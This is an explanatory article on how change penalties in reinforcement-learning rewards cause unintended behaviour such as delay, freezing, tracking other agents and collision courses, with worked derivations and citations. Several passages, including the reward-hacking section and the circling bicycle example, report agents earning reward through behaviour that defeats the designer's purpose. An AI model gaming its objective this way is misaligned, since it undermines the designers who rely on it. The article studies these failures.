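# Unintended side effects of penalties on change in reinforcement learning

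## What penalties on change are and why designers use them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. Designers who use the method for robots, cars or trading programs often add a change penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the program changes what it is doing or alters its surroundings. The purpose is usually modest, such as keeping a drone's motors from overheating or a car from jolting its passengers. But the program learns from its total reward, so a penalty meant to prevent jolts can also result in a higher reward for standing still, reacting late or failing to do something necessary.

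### The basic terms

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ, which describes the present situation, and picks an action aₜ, such as a steering angle or a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward rₜ, a single number that measures how good that step was. The rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state is called its policy, and it is now usually a neural network.

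The agent's goal is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Under the convention in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return. Such a policy is optimal only by the reward as written, and the designer may still dislike it.

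### Three families of penalty

An action-change penalty charges the agent for the difference between its current action and its previous one. The squared form is common:

reward = rₜ − λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty relative to the task reward. The double bars denote the length of a vector, since a robot commands many joints at once. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this term for a legged robot, with λ = 0.1. Other designers leave out the square. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026), the reward for policies that will fly real aircraft contains −0.5‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖. If the action is a single number, the unsquared penalty is λ|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|. Where actions are choices rather than quantities, a designer can subtract a fixed penalty λ whenever aₜ differs from aₜ₋₁.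 A driving reward might penalize every lane change this way, however gentle.

Both the shape and the size of the penalty affect behaviour. Suppose a steering command has to move by ten units. Under the squared form, the penalty is 100λ for a single jump and 10λ for ten one-unit steps, which favours spreading the change out. Under the absolute form, the penalty is 10λ either way, ignoring discounting. With a fixed penalty per switch, the total is λ for the jump and 10λ for the ten steps, which favours moving all at once.

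Some designers write the same idea as a bonus. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trains a legged robot with an arm, using a reward for each joint proportional to exp(−|aₜ − aₜ₋₁|/σ). This reward is highest when the command stays the same and shrinks towards zero as the change grows, at a rate set by σ. It is equivalent to a constant minus a capped penalty, which limits how much one violent movement can reduce the reward. The constant also matters if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because the agent collects the bonus at every step.

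Motion-change penalties apply to the movement itself. If vₜ is velocity and Δt the length of a time step, acceleration is uₜ = (vₜ − vₜ₋₁)/Δt and jerk, the change of acceleration, is (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)/Δt. The penalty is λ times the square of one or the other:

reward = rₜ − λ‖uₜ‖², or reward = rₜ − λ‖(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)/Δt‖²

The legged-robot reward with λ = 0.1 on action change also penalises squared joint acceleration, with a weight of 0.00000025. The two quantities have different units and sizes, so the small weight does not make the acceleration term unimportant. The border between the two families also depends on what the agent controls. If its action is a target speed, a penalty on action change is roughly a penalty on acceleration. If its action is an acceleration, the same formula penalises jerk.

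State-change penalties serve a different purpose, which is harmlessness rather than smoothness. They charge for the distance d between the present state and a baseline state bₜ:

reward = rₜ − λd(sₜ, bₜ)

A household robot, for example, might lose reward for every object that is not where it was when the robot started work. The baseline for comparison could instead be the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, and this choice has large consequences. With this kind of penalty, the agent loses reward at every step until it reverses the change, whereas an action-change penalty applies only when the agent changes its action.

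### Why designers want smooth behaviour

Policies trained only on a task reward tend to jitter, with commands that flip back and forth from one step to the next, sometimes between extremes. An ordinary task reward doesn't discourage this, because in most simulators a sudden motor reversal carries no penalty and resting earns no more reward than moving. Jitter appears even when the physics is trivial. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-dimensional task in which the agent observes its distance from a goal and the perfect action is to move by exactly that distance. The agents instead learned something close to on-off control, pushing hard one way or the other and oscillating as they tried to stay on target.

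Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, attribute rapid changes in an agent's commands partly to the training method. The algorithm adds random noise to the commands so that the agent explores. Some of the resulting rapid signals happen to earn high reward, and the policy learns to reproduce them. On a physical robot, noisy sensors and imperfect motors then amplify the rapid changes until they are visible.

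Jittery control causes problems on real machines. Mysore and colleagues worked on a quadrotor drone whose earlier controllers followed the pilot's commands decently in simulation but overheated the real motors or made the drone unflyable. Training for smoothness cut power consumption by almost 80%. They used a smoothing regulariser, which is a term in the training loss instead of the reward, so the figure indicates how much power jitter can waste but not how much a change penalty would have saved. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, also list mechanical wear and a shorter service life among the effects of jitter.

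Later drones have had the same problem. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), a drone-racing system that flies from camera images, policies often converged on running each motor either at full power or not at all. Such control can be optimal in the simulator, but it overheats or even burns out real motors. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar warning that jerky flight may be optimal under idealised physics but strains real rotors and weakens their control over the aircraft. In both cases the agent correctly optimises its reward, but the simulator leaves out these effects, so designers use a change penalty to stand in for them. This is also why designers may raise the penalty before moving a policy from simulator to hardware, as in the multirotor work above. According to Xie and colleagues, penalising action change in the reward is the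 prevailing approach to that move for four-legged and humanoid robots.

In driving, one reason to penalize change is passenger comfort. De Cooman and colleagues trained five policies to overtake a slow vehicle on a simulated highway, changing only the random seed. All five overtook correctly, but three of them commanded a sideways position that oscillated rapidly, which would have made the ride uncomfortable. In trading, the charge for changing position reproduces a real fee. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) sets it at a rate of 0.0025, as a fair value for traditional brokers and large institutional traders.

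### Why the agent must see its previous action

Standard algorithms rely on the Markov property. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that under this property, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history does not help predict the next state and reward. An action-change penalty breaks this property unless the state includes the previous action.

For example, a car with a given position and speed might have a steering command of −1 or +1. Choosing −1 incurs no penalty if the last command was also −1, but a penalty of λ × 2², or 4λ, if it was +1. An agent that observes only position and speed therefore receives two different rewards for choices it cannot tell apart. It can at best learn some average of the two, and part of the penalty is noise to it.

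The fix is to add the previous action to the state, replacing sₜ with the pair (sₜ, aₜ₋₁), so that the reward again depends only on state and action. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) covers the general case, in which a small state machine tracks whatever history the reward depends on and becomes part of the environment. Trading programs have long used a simpler approach. The agent in *Online Trading Models with Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Forex Market* (2021) receives its last position along with recent price movements, and *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) describes an earlier trading algorithm whose policy also takes the previous action as input. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020), which uses miniature race cars, the state includes the current drive and steering inputs, and the agent chooses only how fast to change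 them.

Penalties that depend on steps further in the past require more memory. A jerk penalty requires the previous acceleration, and the agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) is penalized for inconsistent steering over a short period as well as for abrupt steering changes. Smoothing the policy's commands with a filter does not remove the need for memory. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that a filter has memory too, so the agent must still observe past actions and observations.

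### Side effects, trade-offs and failures to learn

A side effect of a penalty is behaviour the designer did not want that the penalty makes optimal or easier to learn. Not every loss of performance is a side effect, and two agents may stand equally still for different reasons.

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and its reward function subtracts 5 for each lane change. Overtaking takes two changes, so the total penalty is 10. If the time saved is worth 30, the optimal policy overtakes but no longer weaves between lanes for gains of 2 or 3, as the designer intended. If the time saved is worth only 8, the optimal policy follows the lorry to the end of the road, and further training will not help because the fault is in the reward. The agent might also follow the lorry when the time saved is worth 30, because it was penalised for random lane changes early in training, long before it could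 complete an overtaking manoeuvre, and learned never to leave its lane. This is a failure of learning, which a better optimiser would avoid.

A penalty on change can go beyond the intended trade-off and make an agent passive. In *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020), an agent trained at three levels of trading cost traded less often as costs rose, and when they became too high it bought or sold and then held. Holding may be what the owner should want if those costs are real fees, but the same passivity would be a side effect if the penalty stood in for wear or discomfort and was set too high.

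*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) reports an unusually clear case of failed learning. Simulated robots were trained on four manipulation tasks with a reward that gave 75% of the weight to the task and 25% to terms discouraging jerk, effort and uneven action. Agents trained on the full reward from the start succeeded 62.1% of the time, while agents that learned the task before the other terms were added succeeded 97.6% of the time. Average total reward was also higher for the second group, at 0.349 compared with 0.282. Both groups ended training under the same reward, so the weaker agents had missed a policy that was better even with the other terms counted. The experiment used only three random seeds and did not separate the effect of the change terms from that of the effort term. In some of the paper's other environments, learning the task first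 lowered the total reward, mostly where agents earned little from the task and got most of their reward from the other terms. In those environments, the reward itself may have favoured neglecting the task.

Many reports do not give enough information to identify why learning failed. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger smoothness weights overwhelmed the task reward and prevented effective learning. A better training schedule might have rescued those runs, or the best policy under so heavy a penalty might have been to do very little. Christmann and colleagues write that the policy may barely act if the weight is too large, and may ignore the penalty and keep oscillating if it is too small.

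Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose for the reward. Freitag and colleagues apply the term to a robot that stays put to save energy and never learns its task. The term fits best when staying put earns more reward than doing the task would, because a robot that is merely stuck is also missing out on reward.

These cases can look the same from outside, so the kind of evidence behind a claim matters. Researchers can prove which behaviour is optimal under a stated reward and at what penalty weight it becomes optimal, but such a proof doesn't show whether a given algorithm will find that behaviour. In simulation, they can vary the weight while holding everything else fixed, and can retrain an idle agent with another method to see whether it was stuck, but the simulation may leave out the problems that motivated the penalty. Road evidence can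 show that a vehicle hesitates or reacts late in real traffic, but it can seldom link the behaviour to one term of a reward, especially when the software is secret or mixes learned and hand-written parts. Researchers can also audit published rewards to count how many contain a change penalty and check whether the weights could favour inaction, but this doesn't show that any trained agent stood still.

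## What theory predicts for a single agent

Before training an agent on a simple task, a designer can calculate which behaviour a change penalty makes optimal. The calculations below assume that the agent is alone in its environment and has found the best policy for its reward, so any delay or inactivity comes from the reward and not from poor training. The worked examples use invented numbers.

### Delay

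Suppose an agent has to match its action aₜ to a fixed target g, such as the right setting for a valve. At each step it pays (aₜ − g)² for being off target and λ(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² for changing its action. Without the penalty it would jump to the target at once. Let eₜ = aₜ − g be the error. Since the target stays put, a change in the action is the same as a change in the error, and the cost of a step is

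eₜ² + λ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)²

An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses eₜ to make this one expression as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives eₜ + λ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁) = 0, and so

eₜ = [λ/(1 + λ)] eₜ₋₁

With λ = 4 the agent keeps 0.80 of its error at each step. After three steps 51% of the original error remains.

An agent that looks far ahead without discounting minimises the sum of all these costs. Each error now appears in two penalties, one for the move that leads to it and one for the move that follows, and the derivative condition becomes

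eₜ + λ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁) − λ(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ) = 0

If the error shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, dividing by λeₜ turns this into

ρ + 1/ρ = 2 + 1/λ

The equation has two roots, which are reciprocals. The root above 1 would make the error grow without limit, so the agent's error is multiplied by the root below 1 at each step. For λ = 4 that root is about 0.61, and 23% of the error remains after three steps. The far-sighted agent moves faster because it considers that an error left in place will reduce its reward at every later step.

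Most reinforcement learning agents fall between these cases because their discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The same derivation gives γρ + 1/ρ = 1 + γ + 1/λ, which reduces to the one-step result at γ = 0 and to the undiscounted result at γ = 1. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 4, ρ is still about 0.61, so the undiscounted formula is the better approximation for typical settings.

The gap between the two agents' delays widens as the penalty weight λ grows. At λ = 100, the one-step agent needs about 70 steps to halve its error, and the far-sighted agent needs about 7. For large λ, the one-step agent's delay grows roughly in proportion to λ, but the far-sighted agent's delay grows roughly with the square root of λ, so quadrupling λ only about doubles it.

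Both agents get arbitrarily close to the target if it stays still long enough. How much the delay matters depends on how often the target moves.

### Moving before there is a reason to

Foresight also makes the agent start changing its action before the target changes. Suppose the right action is 0 until a certain step and 1 from then on, and the agent has known this for a long time. A single jump would incur a large penalty, so the agent spreads the change over steps on both sides of the switch. The derivative condition from above still holds, with the error measured against the target at each step. Before the switch, the action therefore moves away from 0, growing by a factor of 1/ρ at each step. Afterwards, its distance to 1 shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. Joining the two stretches puts the action at ρ/(1 + ρ) one step before the switch and at 1/(1 + ρ) at the switch.

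With λ = 4, the agent has covered 14% of the distance three steps before the target changes, 23% two steps before, 38% one step before, and 62% when it changes. Its total cost is 0.97, compared with 1.56 for the same agent without advance notice of the change.

Moving early can be what the designer hoped for, as when a car slows before a bend. It is a side effect if the old action is needed until the change comes. For example, a robot that has to keep a valve fully open until a tank is full would begin to close it early, accepting a slower fill in exchange for a smoother movement. The agent's state must contain some sign of the coming change, but the designer need not have put it there on purpose. If the change always comes at the same point in an episode, a clock reading is enough. The one-step agent never moves early, because it has no use for this information.

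The penalty distorts the agent's response most when a change is brief. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 for a single step and then returns, a far-sighted agent with full warning and λ = 4 reaches only 0.24 at that step. On the steps just before and after, its action is about 0.15, when it should be 0. The agent therefore misses most of a brief change, even though it would complete the same change if the target stayed at 1.

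### Penalties on input changes in classical control

Control engineers have known about this trade-off for decades. *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter in a process control textbook (Seborg and colleagues, 2011), describes a method that the oil industry developed in the 1970s. At each step, a computer predicts a plant's future output and plans a series of input changes that minimises a weighted sum of squared predicted errors and squared input changes. The controller carries out only the first change, takes a new measurement and plans again. The method had over 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, mainly in refineries and petrochemical plants, according to a survey cited in the chapter.

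The penalty on input changes is equivalent to an action-change penalty. In the smallest case, the controller plans one move for a plant whose output follows its input fully one step later. With a weight of 1 on the error and λ on the change, the chapter's general formula gives a move of 1/(1 + λ) times the error. This leaves λ/(1 + λ) of the error, the same fraction as for the one-step agent. Seborg and colleagues also show the trade-off with a different setting, which is how far ahead the controller's predicted output must reach the target. In a simulation of a slow process, increasing this from three to eight sampling intervals made the inputs smoother and the output slower to respond.

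The far-sighted result corresponds to a linear-quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for a linear system with squared costs. Pannocchia and Rawlings (2001), in *The Velocity Algorithm LQR*, study a version that chooses the change in the input instead of the input and counts costs over an unlimited future. For a plant whose output equals its last input, with λ = 4, their equations give a controller that removes 39% of the error at each step. The controller has to store its previous action for the same reason a learning agent has to observe its own.

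In both versions the lasting error is zero. Pannocchia and Rawlings show that their controller reaches the target even when its model of the plant is somewhat wrong, because it steers towards no error and no further change, which are the correct values whatever the model. Holding an input steady incurs no penalty, however large the input is. If the penalty were on the size of the action instead, the agent would stop short of the target. An agent that minimizes (a − g)² + λa² settles at g/(1 + λ), which for λ = 4 is a fifth of the way to the target.

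The guarantee fails when the plant cannot reach the target, for example because a valve is already fully open. The error then never vanishes and its sum over an unlimited future is infinite, so the controller has to plan over a limited number of steps. Pannocchia and Rawlings found two odd consequences. Where the system comes to rest depends on how many steps the controller plans ahead, which has nothing to do with the task. The controller can also stay still indefinitely while its plan still contains moves, because the first planned move is zero, the later ones are not, and it makes the same plan again at the next step.

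These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning. The designer of a learning agent seldom has the nearly linear model that usually lets a control engineer compute the delay before switching the controller on. The task reward is also rarely a simple squared error. The formula for ρ still gives a useful first estimate of how much delay a penalty weight will cause around a steady operating point.

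### Squared and absolute penalties

A squared penalty is smaller when a change is spread over more steps, as in the earlier steering example, but a car that brakes more gradually travels further before it stops. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has to stop, and the penalty applies to the change in speed from one step to the next, with λ = 1. If the car slows evenly over n steps, the squared penalty is 100/n and the absolute penalty is 10, whatever n is. The last column gives the braking distance, assuming each step lasts half a second and the car holds each new speed for the whole step.

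| Steps taken to stop | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty | Distance while braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 m |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 m |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 47.5 m |

The pattern holds even though no real car could stop within one such step. Under the squared penalty, taking twenty steps instead of five reduces the agent's total penalty by 15 but requires almost 40 m more road. With a clear view ahead, the agent will begin braking sooner. The squared penalty causes a problem when the need to stop appears late. Suppose a collision ends the episode and carries a penalty of 50. With five steps' notice, the penalty for stopping is 20, so the agent stops. With one step's notice, the penalty for stopping is 100, and the optimal policy is to drive into the obstacle without braking. Under the absolute penalty, stopping is better than colliding in both cases.

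Squaring also nearly removes the penalty on small changes. If the car's speed changes by 0.1 m/s at every step, the squared penalty is 0.01 per step, so ten thousand steps of this jitter add up to the same penalty as one immediate stop. Under the absolute penalty, a hundred steps would be enough. This is awkward for a designer whose main complaint is jitter, because a weight large enough to suppress it under the squared penalty also makes the penalty for an emergency manoeuvre enormous.

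The absolute penalty also has drawbacks. It gives the agent no reason to prefer a gentle stop to a violent one, so it does little for passengers. If the agent discounts the future, it has a mild reason to delay changes, since at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 10 incurred twenty steps from now counts as about 8.2. The penalty can stop an agent from moving at all, as the next calculation shows.

### Freezing

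A fixed penalty per switch puts a price on acting. Suppose that switching to a better action costs 10, and that the better action then earns 0.08 more at every step for ever. Counted from the step of the switch, the gain is worth

0.08(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.08/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the discounted benefit of switching is 8, which is less than the price of 10, so the agent never switches. At γ = 0.995 the benefit is 16, and the agent switches at once. The boundary is at γ = 0.992. Except at that boundary, it is never optimal to switch later rather than now, because the agent faces the same decision at every step and delaying the switch by k steps multiplies its net value by γᵏ. Delay shrinks the net gain of 6 at γ = 0.995, so the agent should switch immediately. It also shrinks the net loss of 2 at γ = 0.99, but the agent avoids that loss entirely only by never switching.

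The task, the penalty and the better action are identical in the two cases. All that differs is a discount factor, which many designers choose because training runs well with it. Other technical choices can tip the balance in the same way:

- In an episode of limited length without discounting, the switch pays only if more than 125 steps remain. An agent in shorter episodes never switches.
- Suppose the designer doubles the number of decisions per second and leaves γ at 0.995. Each step now earns 0.04, the gain is worth 8 instead of 16, and an agent that used to switch at once no longer switches at all.

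Christmann and colleagues warn against overly large weights, but whether a weight is too large depends on the gain per step, discount factor, episode length and control rate. A weight copied from a project where it was harmless may therefore paralyse the agent in another.

Absolute penalties produce a partial version of the same effect. Return to the agent with a fixed target and a squared error, but let it pay λ|aₜ − aₜ₋₁| for changes. Moving a tiny distance towards the target reduces the cost of each later step at a rate of 2|e| per unit moved. In total this is worth 2|e|/(1 − γ) per unit, and the price per unit is λ. The agent therefore stays where it is whenever

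|e| ≤ λ(1 − γ)/2

With λ = 4, an agent that looks one step ahead leaves errors of up to 2 units uncorrected, and an agent with γ = 0.99 leaves errors of up to 0.02 units. Each agent reduces a larger error only to its limit and then stops for good.

A squared penalty creates no such zone in this task. Halving the size of a move halves its benefit but quarters its penalty, so the benefit of a small enough move always outweighs its penalty. The squared penalty therefore causes delay rather than the permanent error that the absolute penalty causes. This difference depends on the agent being able to make small moves. If it can only choose between first and second gear, a squared penalty amounts to a fixed penalty of λ per change.

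### Potential-based shaping

One kind of added reward is guaranteed not to alter which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding a term F to the task reward to guide the agent while it learns. They considered terms built from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

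Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated data selection, restates the theorem in full. If F has this form, every policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it. Otherwise, there is some environment and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it.

The first half holds because the intermediate potentials cancel. In the sum of discounted shaping rewards along any path, each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy that starts in s₀ then receives the same extra return, −Φ(s₀), which cannot change how the policies rank.

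*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that, for tasks that end, later work added the requirement that the leftover term must not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential to zero in every final state. Without discounting, the theorem also needs a final state that every policy is certain to reach and that yields no further reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives these conditions along with the proof.

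Klassen's slides also give an example of how shaping can fail without a potential. A bicycle loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward added, and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same failure in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

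A change penalty fails the same test, but with the opposite sign. Suppose the state includes the previous action, and the agent goes from action 0 to action 1 and back while everything else returns to where it was. A squared, absolute or fixed penalty subtracts λ for each switch, or 2λ in total. Rewards from an undiscounted potential sum to zero around any loop, so no potential can reproduce the penalty. The bicycle circled because loops added reward, whereas a change penalty subtracts reward on every loop that involves a change, which gives the agent a reason to avoid such loops even when the task calls for them.

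Even with discounting, the penalty cannot be derived from a potential. Suppose two agents start in the same state with previous action 0. One repeats action 0 forever and incurs no penalty. The other switches to action 1 and stays there, incurring a penalty of λ. If the penalty came from a potential, both agents would receive the same total from it, −Φ(s₀).

It follows that no positive weight, however small, is safe for every task. But the theorem shows only that a harmful case exists somewhere. In a given task, the gain from acting may be so large that the best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising, for each task, all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies. This is more relevant to a designer with a particular robot, though applying it requires knowing a good deal about the task's optimal policies.

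A potential-based version of the penalty would not be much use, because potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies. Jittery control that is optimal in the simulator would stay optimal, and a smooth policy that was equally good would gain no advantage over it. A penalty on change reduces jitter by changing which policies are best, and this also makes its side effects possible.

Several researchers have tried to extend the theorem to more kinds of reward. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change over time. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential that depends on both. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion, which would seem to cover change penalties, can alter the optimal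 policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends on the action shifts the estimated values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add these shifts back before it chooses an action. An agent that did this with a smoothness term would follow the same policy as it would without the term.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) class a published penalty on lane changes as reward shaping, since changing lanes is not bad in itself and staying in lane is only a rule of thumb for driving well. They point out that the penalty would discourage a car from moving to a lane farther from a pedestrian or another vehicle that is behaving unpredictably. They also warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who watches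 only early training may therefore mistake the penalty for an improvement.

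## What theory predicts when other agents are present

A lone agent causes nearly every change it is penalized for. Other agents nearby also cause changes, and depending on what the penalty measures, the best policy may then be to follow them, steer into them, queue behind them or refuse to give way. The four illustrations below use invented numbers, and each agent has again found the best policy for its reward.

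### Own motion and relative state

An own-motion penalty applies to something the agent controls, such as its steering command or speed. Another agent's movement does not directly affect this penalty. A relative-state penalty applies to change in a quantity that involves both agents, such as the distance or direction from one to the other. It is a state-change penalty, and its baseline is usually the situation one step earlier. An agent that stands still incurs it whenever the other agent moves.

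*A Differential Game Model of Opinion Dynamics* (2017) combines both kinds of penalty in one formula. The model penalises each person for changing opinion quickly, for giving up their original views and for disagreeing with their neighbours. If we replace "opinion" with "speed", the penalty on quick changes becomes a penalty on acceleration, which is part of an agent's own motion. The penalty on disagreement becomes a relative-state penalty, because the gap between two agents on a line changes exactly when their speeds differ.

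A designer could add a relative-state penalty without meaning to. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) trains a drone to fly into other drones. The drone's neural network receives the target's estimated position and velocity relative to the drone, and measurements of the drone's own motion. The reward penalises changes in the four actuator commands, which is an own-motion penalty. If it had penalised changes in the network's inputs instead, the drone would have lost reward every time the target manoeuvred.

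### Tracking

Suppose an agent on a straight track should stand still, and its task cost is the square of its speed v. Another agent moves along the track at 2 m/s. The designer also penalises change in the agent's position relative to the other, with a weight of 3. The relative position changes at a rate of v − 2, so the cost per second is

v² + 3(v − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (1×0 + 3×2)/(1 + 3) = 1.5 m/s

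Standing still, as the task requires, incurs a penalty of 12 per second, while moving at 1.5 m/s incurs a penalty of 3. The best speed is an average of the speed the task requires and the other agent's speed, weighted by the two penalties. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) contains the same result for opinions. In equilibrium, each person's stated opinion is a weighted average of their internal opinion and their neighbours' stated opinions.

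With squared costs, even a light penalty causes some tracking. At a weight of 0.1, the agent moves at 0.18 m/s. With absolute costs, where the agent minimises |v| + λ|v − 2|, it stands still for any weight below 1 and moves at the full 2 m/s for any weight above 1. A designer who tested a weight of 0.9 would therefore see no side effect, but raising the weight slightly above 1 would produce complete tracking.

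The choice of baseline also matters. If the penalty is based on the change in relative position since the start, rather than since the previous step, the agent eventually moves at the full 2 m/s, even with squared penalties and weights of 1 and 3. At any lower speed the gap would keep growing, and the penalty for it would soon exceed the penalty for moving.

Tracking requires a penalty on relative state. If the penalty applies only to changes in the agent's own speed or action, the agent incurs no penalty by standing still, whatever the other agent does. The effect also disappears if the other agent stops or happens to move at the speed the task requires. The agent can therefore also avoid the penalty by blocking the other agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, warn that penalties on changes to the environment can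 reward preventing other agents' actions.

The distortion can spread when both agents have such a reward. Suppose one agent should stand still, the other should move at 2 m/s, and each is penalised for relative motion with a weight of 3. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own speed, is at 0.86 and 1.14 m/s. Both agents therefore move at roughly 1 m/s, and neither does its task. Their combined penalty is 1.96 per second. It would be 1.85 if they matched each other more closely, at 0.92 and 1.08 m/s, but each agent ignores how its own speed affects the other's penalty.

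Only the task cost keeps these speeds apart. Without it, the agents could settle on any common speed without penalty. The agents in *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game* (2017) are similarly pulled in two directions, by penalties for differing from their neighbours and for departing from their own initial opinions. They are also penalized for changing quickly. The paper shows that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

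Learning agents can find a matching policy by trial and error. Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019), in *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, simulated agents that all moved at the same fixed speed and chose only how far to turn. A learner's only feedback was a penalty of 1 whenever the number of neighbours within its range fell. A single learner among 200 agents that already flocked at first lost a neighbour on about half of its steps. After training, it lost one on about a tenth of its steps and had learned exactly the others' steering rule, which was to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Groups made up entirely of beginners learned the same rule.

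The reward did not depend on direction, and the learning rule accounted for only one step ahead. The reward was designed to keep agents together, so the flocking was not a side effect. The result shows that a penalty on one relative quantity, the number of neighbours in range, can lead agents to match another, their direction. Speed was fixed, so the experiment did not test whether agents would match that too.

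### Approach

A penalty on change in the other agent's bearing, the compass direction in which the agent sees it, can have a more dangerous result. Suppose the other agent is 100 m north and moves east at 5 m/s. If the agent stands still, the bearing begins to change at 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees) per second. If the agent also moves east at 5 m/s, the other agent stays due north, however fast the agent moves towards or away from it.

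| Agent's velocity | Total speed | Bearing of the other agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m/s | Swings east | The other moves away |
| 5 m/s east | 5 m/s | Stays north | They travel side by side, 100 m apart |
| 5 m/s east, 12 m/s north | 13 m/s | Stays north | They collide after 8.3 seconds |
| 5 m/s east, 12 m/s south | 13 m/s | Stays north until they are far apart and after | The gap grows by 12 m every second |

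The bearing penalty is zero in the last three rows. It fixes the agent's eastward speed, but the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, depends on the task reward. If that reward penalizes the extra energy used at higher speeds, the agent travels alongside at 5 m/s, the lowest speed that holds the bearing. If the task reward favors progress north and the agent's top speed is 13 m/s, the agent takes the collision course, unless its reward also includes a large enough penalty for collisions.

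A collision cost may not be enough to make the agent pass at a comfortable distance, because the bearing changes quickly in a near miss. If the agent passes the other in a straight line at a relative speed of 12 m/s, the squared rate of bearing change, summed over the whole pass, is about 0.9 at a distance of 20 m, 3.8 at 5 m and 19 at 1 m. On an exact collision course it is zero until impact. Among these paths, the penalty therefore favours either a very wide berth or a direct hit.

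This effect also requires a relative-state penalty. If the designer instead penalises the agent's own turns or changes of speed, the bearing can change without penalty. A bearing penalty also weakens with distance, because the same sideways motion moves a distant object through a smaller angle. At 1,000 m, the stationary agent's squared penalty would be a hundredth of what it is at 100 m.

Sailors use the same geometry to recognise danger. If another ship's bearing stays constant while its range decreases, the two will collide unless one of them acts. Under the international collision regulations, reproduced in *Navigation Rules* (2026) by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, crews must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. A risk can still exist when the bearing does change, if the other vessel is very large, is a tow or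 is at close range. An agent penalised for changes in bearing gets its best reward when the bearing stays constant, which sailors learn to treat as a warning.

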